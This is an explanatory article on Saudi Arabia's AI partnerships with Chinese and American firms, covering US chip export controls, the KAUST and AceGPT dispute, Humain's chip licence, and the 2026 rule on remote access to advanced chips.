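# Saudi-China AI ties and concerns over technology leakage

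## Saudi AI bodies, the 2020 agreements with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, and US chip controls

Saudi Arabia is building a national AI industry with technology from two rivals, the United States and China. American companies supply its most advanced AI chips. Chinese companies supply cloud services, AI models and training, and Chinese researchers work in Saudi universities. American officials worry that this mixture allows technology leakage, meaning that controlled technology, the use of it, or the knowledge of how to build or run it passes to a party that US law bars from receiving it, in this case China.

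Saudi Arabia's data authority signed AI agreements with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud in October 2020, two years before the United States cut China off from the best AI chips and three years before it required a licence to export such chips to Saudi Arabia.

### The Saudi institutions

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) runs national policy on data and AI. The government founded it in 2019, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board. A press release on Zawya (2020) describes its three arms: one regulates data, another operates the government's data systems and cloud, and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) carries out the AI strategy.

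Humain, an AI company, is responsible for building large data centres and also offers AI models. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 and remains its largest shareholder. In September 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported a partnership between Humain and the communications ministry. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university, runs the Shaheen supercomputers. It also has ties to the policy side through a memorandum with SDAIA's AI centre, announced in KAUST (2021), to open a joint research centre.

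None of these bodies can rely on domestic supply alone. Saudi Arabia makes no advanced AI chips. The Chinese company MiniMax built Humain's flagship Arabic model on commission, according to Xinhua's *آفاق جديدة للتعاون الصيني-السعودي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Skilled staff were also scarce when the government launched its national AI strategy in October 2020. The strategy aimed for 20,000 data and AI specialists and $20 billion of investment within about a decade, The National reported. At the time, SDAIA valued the entire Saudi data and AI economy at $4–5 billion, according to Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA partners with Huawei to launch National AI Capability Development Program* (2020).

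Majid Altuwaijri, then head of NCAI, explained the reasoning in an interview published in China Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Huawei sign deal to develop Arabic-specific AI* (2020). He said that Arabic was "really under-served when it comes to AI technologies" and that a country starting late needed strategic partners to move fast.

### The memoranda of 22 October 2020

SDAIA held its first Global AI Summit online on 21 and 22 October 2020. On the second day it signed memoranda of understanding with Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and IBM. Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecoms and computing equipment, and Alibaba Cloud is the cloud arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba.

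Huawei's memorandum was mainly about training people. Under the terms that Zawya (2020) published, Huawei would help NCAI train Saudi AI engineers and students and would support its work on Arabic-language AI. The two sides would also "explore" an AI Capability Platform, meant to adapt technology to local needs, and a scheme to train researchers and developers. Altuwaijri said that work on written and spoken Arabic had already begun. An agency report in China Daily adds that the agreement covered how the kingdom could benefit from Huawei hardware, which the official release does not mention.

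Alibaba Cloud was to work on smart cities, which use data and AI to run services such as traffic, energy, health and public safety. This was the most specific of the plans, as Altuwaijri named both a product, Alibaba's City Brain, and a starting place, Riyadh. He also said part of the work would involve facial recognition, and that the algorithms would need more training because many Saudi men wear headdresses and many women cover their faces.

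IBM's part covered training and uses of AI in health care and energy. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia signs strategic MoUs with three technology giants on AI* (2020) gave the American company the same prominence as the two Chinese ones. SDAIA was taking partners from wherever it could find them, so the day's agreements are hard to read as a turn to China. Washington had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, but no American rule on AI chips yet gave Riyadh a reason to choose between American and Chinese partners.

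A memorandum of understanding records what its parties intend to do together. It usually creates no legally enforceable duty and leaves prices, quantities and deadlines to later contracts, which may never follow. The October 2020 announcements fit that pattern, with no budget, no number of trainees for Huawei to teach and no delivery date for City Brain. *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI* (Arab News, 2020) quotes Mishari Almishari, deputy director of SDAIA's National Information Center, as saying that clear work procedures had to come "before we reach the phase of agreements". He was speaking generally, but his remark suggests that officials saw the summit as a preliminary step.

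### What the agreements produced

No public record links either Chinese memorandum to a trained engineer, a language tool or a working city system. There is evidence of related activity, some of it similar enough in subject to suggest a connection.

SDAIA and Huawei signed a second memorandum on training in September 2024. Its aims, as described in *Saudi Arabia, Huawei sign MOU to train, develop talent* (Cheng, 2024), overlap heavily with those of the 2020 memorandum. Cheng gave no count of people trained under the first memorandum. The second signing could mean that the first round went well or that it achieved little.

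Huawei made larger claims that same month in a company press release, *Huawei Cloud Introduces AI-ready Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia* (Al Bawaba, 2024). It said it had trained more than 3,000 university students in information and communications technology and was helping the Saudi government build a platform for sharing data between departments. It also said the government had used Huawei Cloud to develop its own Arabic language model, which supported more than 20 applications. Training, Arabic and a shared platform were all on the 2020 list, but the release does not mention the memorandum. The students were not necessarily AI engineers, and the only source for these claims is Huawei, which sells the cloud services.

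SDAIA's own training numbers are much bigger, and Huawei cannot simply be credited with a share of them. Samai, a programme SDAIA ran with the education and human resources ministries, taught over one million citizens about AI, according to the Saudi Ministry of Education's *A National Celebration*. SDAIA has also worked on specialist training with Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI. KFUPM, a Saudi technical university, hosted one of their joint courses for 20 of its own people and a group from outside the university (KFUPM, 2025).

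There is even less public evidence that the Alibaba plan was carried out, and none that City Brain is running in Riyadh. The closest thing to it is a data laboratory for smart-city trials that Riyadh Municipality agreed to set up with SDAIA. The city describes the laboratory as relying on SDAIA's own technical skills.

Huawei worked with SDAIA in 2020 and has since found partners in other Saudi public bodies. The National Housing Company's technology arm signed AI and smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance in June 2026 (Arab News, *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance*, 2026). Three months later, Huawei signed a training memorandum with Prince Sattam bin Abdulaziz University (Alshammari, *New partnership will equip Saudi talent with future-ready tech skills*, 2026).

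The 2020 memoranda are weak evidence of leakage because they aimed to bring Chinese technology and teaching into Saudi Arabia, while leakage would move technology from Saudi Arabia to China. They matter because they put Chinese suppliers and staff in contact with Saudi institutions before restricted American chips began to arrive under licence.

### How the chip controls reached Saudi Arabia

An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send a controlled item to a given buyer abroad. After delivery, sending the item on to another country, which the rules call a re-export, can also require permission, as can handing it to a new user within the same country. BIS can also write conditions into a licence, such as limits on who may use the chips.

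The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 and restated its reasons a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to BIS, advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS also said China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Under the 2023 rule, licensing officers therefore had to start from a presumption of denial for China.

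That rule also covered Saudi Arabia from 17 November 2023. It extended the chip licence requirement to every country that BIS places in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) or D:5 (US arms embargo), except those also in A:5 or A:6, which receive more favourable treatment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) listed Saudi Arabia among the countries affected.

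Saudi Arabia needs a licence for AI chips because it is listed under D:4, an older classification about missiles that BIS reused to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The listing is not a finding that any Saudi body had passed technology on.

The public rules support November 2023 as the earliest date for Saudi licence requirements, but some Saudi buyers may have needed licences slightly earlier. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that Washington had imposed a licence requirement on its A100 and H100 chips for certain customers, including some in the Middle East. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips* noted that the company did not name the countries.

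Under the 2023 rule, licence applications for countries outside D:5 and Macau carried a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. An application to ship chips to a Saudi university would therefore have faced a presumption of approval, while one for a Chinese company's data centre in Riyadh would have faced a presumption of denial. The headquarters test applies everywhere. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, gave the example of a chip shipped to Ireland for a Chinese-owned company, which also needs a licence.

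The licence requirement for Saudi Arabia remained in place through later policy changes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce. BIS still required licences for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms.

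According to that July 2026 document, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. But in August 2026 BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, still listed Saudi Arabia in Group D and in no part of Group A.

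### Four routes of leakage

China could gain from American chips in Saudi Arabia in four ways, and a licence covers them unevenly.

Diversion is the physical transfer of chips from an approved buyer to one who is not approved. In 2023, banned A100 and H100 chips were on sale in Chinese black markets. In *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, Lin took this as a sign that vendors had bought the chips in other countries and resold them. Lin's account gives no evidence of Saudi sellers. A licence covers diversion directly, because resale to China is itself an export that BIS has not permitted, but the transfer is difficult to detect.

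A Chinese AI company can use American chips remotely without the chips being moved. If it rented several thousand of them in a Riyadh data centre, sent its data over the network, trained a model and downloaded the result, it would gain most of what the export ban was meant to deny it. For years licensing dealt with this poorly, because the exporter's customer was the Saudi owner of the data centre and the Chinese tenant might arrive later. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could forbid such rentals as a condition of a particular licence. Since November 2026, the BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for large-scale rentals of this kind wherever the data centre is. Small rentals are still governed by the conditions of individual licences.

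Joint research can transfer know-how even if no chips are shipped and no one shares access to a computing account. Altuwaijri said in 2020 that Saudi and Huawei researchers would work together on various technologies. If such a team later used restricted American chips, its Huawei members could take home what they learned about running large clusters and training models on them. No public evidence shows that this happened. The closest Saudi case is the 2023 dispute over Chinese researchers and Nvidia chips at KAUST.

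Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology, such as chip designs or technical data, to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. Much of the skill of training a model is not controlled technology, so preventing particular people from accessing a machine generally requires a condition in the export licence.

The last route is Chinese equipment or software inside a system that also holds American technology. A supplier that installs, updates and repairs part of a network often keeps privileged access to it, and may be able to see what runs there or copy data out. Huawei's platform for sharing data between Saudi government departments raises this concern. There is no public evidence that Huawei has misused the platform or that it connects to restricted American chips.

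A licence for an Nvidia server does not by itself restrict the switches, storage or cloud software used with it. The US government can restrict those only by attaching conditions to the sale, such as requiring the buyer to keep Chinese equipment out of the data centre.

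## Chinese researchers and Nvidia chips at KAUST

In October 2023, people at KAUST told the Financial Times they feared that the university's Chinese ties would stop it from getting the American chips for its new supercomputer, Shaheen III. Western officials worried that China would benefit from such chips once they reached the Gulf. The chips arrived in 2025 under a US licence, and KAUST kept its Chinese partners. There is no public evidence that controlled technology has leaked from the university to China.

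### AceGPT and the university's Chinese ties

The newspaper's report, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and Liu, 2023), centred on AceGPT, a language model for Arabic. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, had launched it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. KAUST was still waiting for the chips, and one person aware of the matter said that many of those involved had warned the university's leaders about Chinese relationships "jeopardising the supercomputer".

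AceGPT itself was a modest project. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) describes how the team took LLaMA 2, a model whose trained parameters the American company Meta had published, and trained it further on Arabic and English text. Five of the paper's 20 authors were at KAUST and the rest were in Shenzhen. One researcher from each side handled the main training run. The group put its code, data and models online, so any finished product its Chinese members gained was also available for anyone to download.

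The university's ties to Shenzhen went well beyond this model. KAUST signed research agreements with institutions in the city in March 2023, as Saudi Gazette's *KAUST partnerships in China to accelerate knowledge, technology exchange* (2023) reported. On 14 September the mayor of Shenzhen visited the campus with 50 delegates, and KAUST signed memoranda on research, training and staff exchanges with several institutions, including both of Xu's AceGPT partners.

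KAUST said at the time that about 20% of its students, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers and 9% of its faculty came from mainland China. It offered the figures as proof that the exchange was thriving, while Kerr and colleagues cited them as one reason for concern. The figures cover the whole university, so they do not show how many of these people worked on AI or used KAUST's computers.

An earlier Financial Times article, *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips*, which Today in the Markets reposted, gave more direct evidence about AI staff. It described a KAUST laboratory where mainly Chinese researchers were building the university's own large language model. Two KAUST sources said many Chinese AI specialists had come because the United States would not let them study or work there. They had graduated from Chinese universities on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign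 organisations that face special export restrictions.

### The chips reported and the chips installed

In September 2022, just before the first broad US controls on AI chips for China, insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022) reported that KAUST had chosen the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to build Shaheen III. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that KAUST would receive at least 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $120 million, by the end of the year, and that Shaheen III would run 700 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper "superchips".

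The finished machine has 2,800 GH200 Grace Hopper superchips, four in each of 700 nodes (separate computers), according to KAUST's user leaflet *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026). That total matches neither number. A GH200 joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor (GPU) of the same generation as the H100. The "700 Grace Hoppers" were therefore probably the nodes, and the "3,000 H100s" may well have been a rounded count of the 2,800 superchips. A separate purchase of H100s is possible, but no public record shows that any arrived.

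The licensing process does not seem to have reduced the order. Lee's September 2023 slides, *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East*, listed a plan for 704 nodes, or 2,816 superchips. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, lists 574,464 cores for the installed system. Each superchip has 204 cores across its two processors, so the installed system also has 2,816 superchips.

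The delivery was late, however. Lee's schedule had the GPU section running in 2024, but KAUST did not take ownership of the GPUs until October 2025. The university announced in *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) that HPE had transferred them "in full compliance with the export license conditions" set by BIS. The other section of Shaheen III, which uses ordinary processors from the American company AMD, was working in 2023 and ranked 20th in the world that November, according to KAUST.

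BIS must therefore have granted the licence by October 2025, though neither its date nor its conditions are public. From November 2023, any Saudi buyer of such chips needed a licence, whoever its research partners were, so the delay is poor evidence that Washington was punishing KAUST for its Chinese ties.

### What KAUST's replies answered

KAUST told the Financial Times that AceGPT was "an individual research project by one of our professors" and had not run on its existing supercomputer, Shaheen II. Shaheen II had no GPUs, as The Next Platform noted, so it was an unlikely place to train a language model anyway. Lee's slides show that the university's AI work ran on a separate cluster called Ibex.

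Huang and colleagues trained AceGPT on 24 Nvidia A100 chips and used eight for later stages, but in describing the training they do not say where the chips were. They could have been in Saudi Arabia or China, since KAUST reportedly owned at least 200 A100s and Chinese institutes could buy them legally until autumn 2022. The job was small. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each model parameter and each token, or fragment of text, used in training. By that estimate, the main training of the two versions of AceGPT together took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly eight days on 24 A100s running at 40% of their top speed.

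The description of AceGPT as one professor's project also became harder to defend. Xu's group and its Shenzhen partners later built a successor, AraLLaMA. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2024) credits the work to a joint laboratory of KAUST and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, and acknowledges support from KAUST's research fund, China's national science foundation and several Shenzhen programmes.

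AraLLaMA is also the best public evidence that the Shenzhen partners did not depend on KAUST for computing power. By the end of 2024, the collaboration that had alarmed KAUST's staff was doing its largest known training run on Chinese hardware. The group trained AraLLaMA on 2,368 Huawei Ascend 910A processors, in runs of seven and 11 days. That is almost 100 times the number of chips used in AceGPT's main training. Shaheen III would still be attractive to a Chinese laboratory, because a Hopper chip is much faster than an Ascend 910A.

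KAUST next replied that it had contracted HPE to deliver a complete system, and that HPE had chosen Nvidia's chips and was buying them. This described the contract fairly but did little to address the fear of leakage, because KAUST would still be the final user.

The university also said that only its own system administrator and HPE's teams had "physical and system software access" to Shaheen III. That restriction makes it hard to remove a chip or tamper with the machine, but it does little to control remote access by ordinary users. Shaheen II had served 1,467 such users.

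KAUST does control who those users are. Its *KSL Shaheen HPC Systems Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) shows that KAUST added a check on users' organisations in November 2022, almost a year before the Financial Times story, and links to the US government's list of restricted parties in March 2024. By November 2024, KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) treated both Ibex and the AMD section of Shaheen III as subject to US export rules, with limits on access and use.

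Users of the GPU section must log in through a virtual desktop hosted by KAUST. KAUST's guide for these users also restricts access while they are travelling in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If KAUST enforces these rules, a laboratory in Shenzhen could not easily rent or borrow Shaheen III remotely.

Checks on a user's location and organisation would not stop a Chinese postdoctoral researcher who lives on the KAUST campus, because that person is in Saudi Arabia and belongs to KAUST. The licence may contain a condition on nationality or previous universities, but the public documents do not show whether it does. Such a condition would affect KAUST heavily, since a third of its postdoctoral researchers are reportedly from mainland China.

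### Know-how carried by people

Martin Chorzempa, a China specialist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, raised this possibility in DW's *Trump helps Gulf states become AI powers amid China fears* (2025). He suggested that, besides diversion and remote access, China could gain by sending people to work in the region and learn. Many talented Chinese researchers cannot go to the United States and lack chips at home. Chorzempa called their access to chips in the Gulf an open question and said it would be "a key US concern". He was speaking about the Gulf in general and gave no example from KAUST.

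The practical skill at stake is getting many chips to work together on a model too large for one. Developers have to divide the model among the chips, keep them all busy, and recover when some fail partway through a run that lasts weeks. KAUST's restrictions on logins and hardware cannot stop a researcher who has learned this from using it in a later job.

There is a little evidence that people from Chinese universities have worked with GPUs at KAUST. A KAUST staff member told Kerr and colleagues that Chinese universities supplied cheaper interns and students for routine work, including testing GPUs. However, people learn much less from routine tests than from a large training run, and the staff member was speaking before Shaheen III's GPUs arrived.

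The AraLLaMA project suggests that China would gain less from KAUST than feared. Its developers had already spread a model over more than 2,000 processors, and they published the main settings they used, so anyone can learn from them. KAUST also benefited, because its researchers gained experience with Huawei's chips. Shaheen III could give Chinese researchers practice with a large cluster of recent Nvidia hardware, which is harder to get legally in China. The value of that practice depends on who uses the machine and where they work next, and there appears to be no public data on either.

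Chinese universities that work for the military are a more serious concern, and the best-documented Gulf case is in the UAE. The Jamestown Foundation's *MBZUAI Partners with US Tech, Collaborates with PLA Scientists* traced joint research between Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, and each of the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the armed forces. It also named researchers who had left MBZUAI for posts at these universities. No comparable study of KAUST seems to exist. The nearest equivalent is the claim about graduates of blacklisted universities, but it rests on two unnamed sources. It also concerns where people studied, which does not show that they still work with those universities or pass anything to them.

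Some commentary has treated the fear as an established fact. In *China and the Middle East*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Masa Rick suggested that the greatest benefit of working with Gulf universities might be a way around US chip sanctions. Rick cited KAUST's staff figures and the reported order for 3,000 chips, but gave no example of a Chinese organisation using a chip at KAUST.

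### Byrne's pledge and the Shenzhen hub

KAUST's public tone on China changed with its president. Tony Chan, who led the university during the dispute, had expanded its links with China and co-written a September 2023 essay in Foreign Policy that urged America to stop trying to prevent China's rise. According to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*, his successor, the Australian neuroscientist Edward Byrne, indicated soon after his appointment in 2024 that KAUST would put US technology first and would cut its ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips.

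The promise was conditional, and KAUST has not had to break with China to get its chips. The clearest sign of its continuing ties is the KAUST Innovation Hub in Shenzhen, which helps the university's researchers and Saudi start-ups find manufacturers, partners and investors there. In January 2024, three months after the Financial Times story, KAUST named Xu, the professor behind AceGPT, as the hub's director. That month the hub brought 45 founders, students and would-be entrepreneurs from Saudi Arabia to Shenzhen for two weeks of training.

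The hub remained active after the GPUs changed hands. In November 2025 it held a week-long course for KAUST researchers in partnership with a Tsinghua University research institute, according to the briefing for KAUST's *ShenTech Commercialization Bootcamp* (2025). In July 2026 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, visited the hub and met the ninth group of entrepreneurs on one of its programmes. The visit came at the end of a tour on which he also discussed AI and cloud computing with Huawei, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

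The hub's published services are commercial development, support for new companies, training and partnerships. None involves access to Shaheen III. The hub does keep KAUST's researchers in regular contact with Chinese engineers and investors, and they can exchange ideas at those meetings. Washington appears to have tolerated this. If the chip licence had required KAUST to close the hub, KAUST could hardly have held the November course while stating that it complied in full.

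## What Washington asks in exchange for chips

KAUST received its chips without cutting ties with its Chinese partners. Humain wants far more chips than KAUST and has made at least one public promise about China to get them, but most of the terms it accepted are secret.

### Slower licences and Alat's offer to leave China

In spring 2024, American officials slowed the licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the region's AI plans for security risks, Bloomberg News reported that May. Most Saudi applications carried a presumption of approval, but a long review could still delay an order without officials refusing it.

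Earlier that month Amit Midha, the chief executive of Alat, had told Bloomberg that his company would divest from China if the United States asked. Alat is a PIF company that makes electronics and industrial equipment. Midha said American officials had so far asked Alat only to keep its Chinese and American supply chains separate. Washington does not seem to have made that request, since Alat completed a $2 billion investment in Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, in January 2025.

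In the UAE, the AI company G42 had by then gone much further, as Chavez (2025) describes in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement between the two companies, which the US and UAE governments helped shape. G42 agreed to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese customers, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Although the agreement did not require it, G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. In September 2024, Washington approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The agreement's text is not public, but it seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs in G42's buildings.

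### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case bargaining with fixed quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy them. Saudi Arabia was in the large middle group, where each country had a quota.

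BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 TPP. A country in Saudi Arabia's group could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It could receive more if its government signed security arrangements with Washington.

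The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump was in Riyadh that day, and Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with 18,000 of its GB300 chips.

The older licence requirements stayed in force. BIS confirmed this for Chinese-owned companies outside China in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

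### Humain's guarantees and the November 2025 licence

Five months after the Riyadh announcement, no licence for Humain's 18,000 chips had been made public. Chavez found no published agreement between the American and Saudi governments, and no published security agreement for Humain like the one between Microsoft and G42. Humain was not on the BIS list of pre-approved data centre operators. Of the four Gulf projects Chavez compared, the Nvidia deal left the host country with the most control, because Humain would own and run the machines. Chavez expected any licence to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs, audits and American inspections.

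At the end of October 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

That promise covers only Humain's purchases from one supplier. It does not stop the company from using Chinese AI models or renting computing power to Chinese customers, though Humain's unpublished guarantees may. It also does not bind other Saudi public bodies, at least two of which signed agreements with Huawei in 2026.

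On 18 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House said the partnership would give the kingdom American AI systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. Neither government appears to have published the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether Saudi Arabia accepted any specific limits on its work with China.

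The licence came a day later. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS would monitor compliance. The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests the two sides had not settled every detail.

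The published terms go no further than that. Chavez's list of bans and inspections was a forecast made before the licence. Another reported condition, which no public document confirms, would forbid training China's most capable models, known as frontier models, on Humain's chips. Such a ban would block the most valuable kind of remote access, but Chinese companies might still be able to train smaller models or run already trained ones.

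In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what standard to meet. The department does not appear to have done so. Since October 2025, the public has learned that a licence and a partnership exist and how many chips Humain may buy, but not what Humain must do in return.

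Washington keeps its influence over Humain because the licence covers far fewer chips than the company has said it plans to buy. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans to install about 27,000 GPUs, starting before the end of the year. That would fit within the 35,000 the licence allows. But on the day it received the licence, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times the licensed number. If it still wants them, it has to go back to BIS, so it has good reason to keep its promises in the meantime. G42 is in a stronger position, because approved Emirati companies have not needed individual licences since July 2026.

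### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, BIS had no general rule against a Saudi data centre renting American chips to a Chinese company. It had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

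The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A week earlier, Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He later returned to the post.

Under the rule, a company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies or other bodies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. It applies wherever the data centre is, even if the customer's access is indirect. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides each application case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use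 to choose what people see.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them.

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold:

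12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

It takes far fewer of the chips that Humain is buying. Nvidia's specification for the GB300 gives about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for each GPU, and BIS counts whichever bit length produces the highest TPP:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per GPU

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GPUs

Nvidia sells these GPUs in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the threshold. If each of the 35,000 chips in Humain's licence is one GPU, they total 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the threshold. Humain could rent only about 0.6% of that capacity to Chinese companies before the new rule applied.

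Two hundred GB300s are still useful for training AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast at the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek relied on, so 200 of them could repeat the training in roughly eight months. A Chinese laboratory would need far more to train a leading model in 2026. Below the threshold, only the conditions in Humain's own licence restrict such use.

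A licence can also become necessary years after delivery. Suppose Humain filled a data centre with GB300s for Saudi customers and later rented 500 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Humain would need a licence for the change of use, even if another company had exported the chips. This requirement closes much of the earlier gap over customers who start renting chips after delivery.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". No Saudi operator has publicly said it is in this position. The legal status of older rentals is less clear. Morrison Foerster considers several of the statements BIS made about them in the rule open to challenge.

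BIS also extended the licence requirement for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia is not on that list, but its buyers already needed licences. The main change for them is that the limit on rentals now applies to every Saudi data centre with covered chips, whatever its original licence said. The Saudi government also has a reason to enforce the rules, because BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

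The rule does little about Chinese researchers employed by KAUST, because they would ordinarily work for a Saudi institution rather than a Chinese customer.

### Whether counting chips is enough

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued in June 2025 that AI chips cannot be smuggled out in a briefcase because they sit in server racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons. He said an inspector can therefore visit a data centre and count them. The argument has some force for Humain, because its 35,000 GB300s would fill fewer than 500 racks, which a small team could check in a few days.

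Supporters of the sales also argue that refusing to sell would help China. Chavez warned that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu keep building abroad while Washington deliberates. Chavez accepted that some leakage was likely in any overseas project but thought leaving the market to China would be worse. For the Middle East Institute, Soliman argued that clear American standards would encourage other countries to choose American technology too.

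Amin's promise suggests that Humain valued American chips well above anything Huawei could offer, which put Washington in a strong position to demand terms. If Washington had refused to sell, however, Humain would probably have abandoned the promise and could then have turned to Huawei. The risk of losing the Saudi market is therefore a better argument against a ban than against strict conditions.

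Critics reply that an inspector counting racks in Riyadh cannot tell whether the GPUs are being used by a Saudi hospital or an AI company in Shenzhen. The inspector would need records of each customer, its owners and the work it ran, and even then a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary. Chavez thought American officials would have little insight into who was training models once a partner such as Humain was running the machines. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill to control remote access, called the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the export rules, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House has passed his bill.

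The new rule partly addresses this criticism by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. The information still comes from the operators, so American officials need audits or access to logs to check it. Humain's licence may provide for both. Without seeing its text, outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards would detect a hidden Chinese customer.

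Evidence from Southeast Asia also indicates that large servers are easier to move than Sacks suggested. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. They noted that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. China records imports by country of origin, so servers shipped through a third country would produce such a gap. Many servers are legal to sell to China, but those passing through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which the analysts took as a sign of AI hardware. The trade figures make large-scale diversion likely, though they cannot identify the chips in each shipment.

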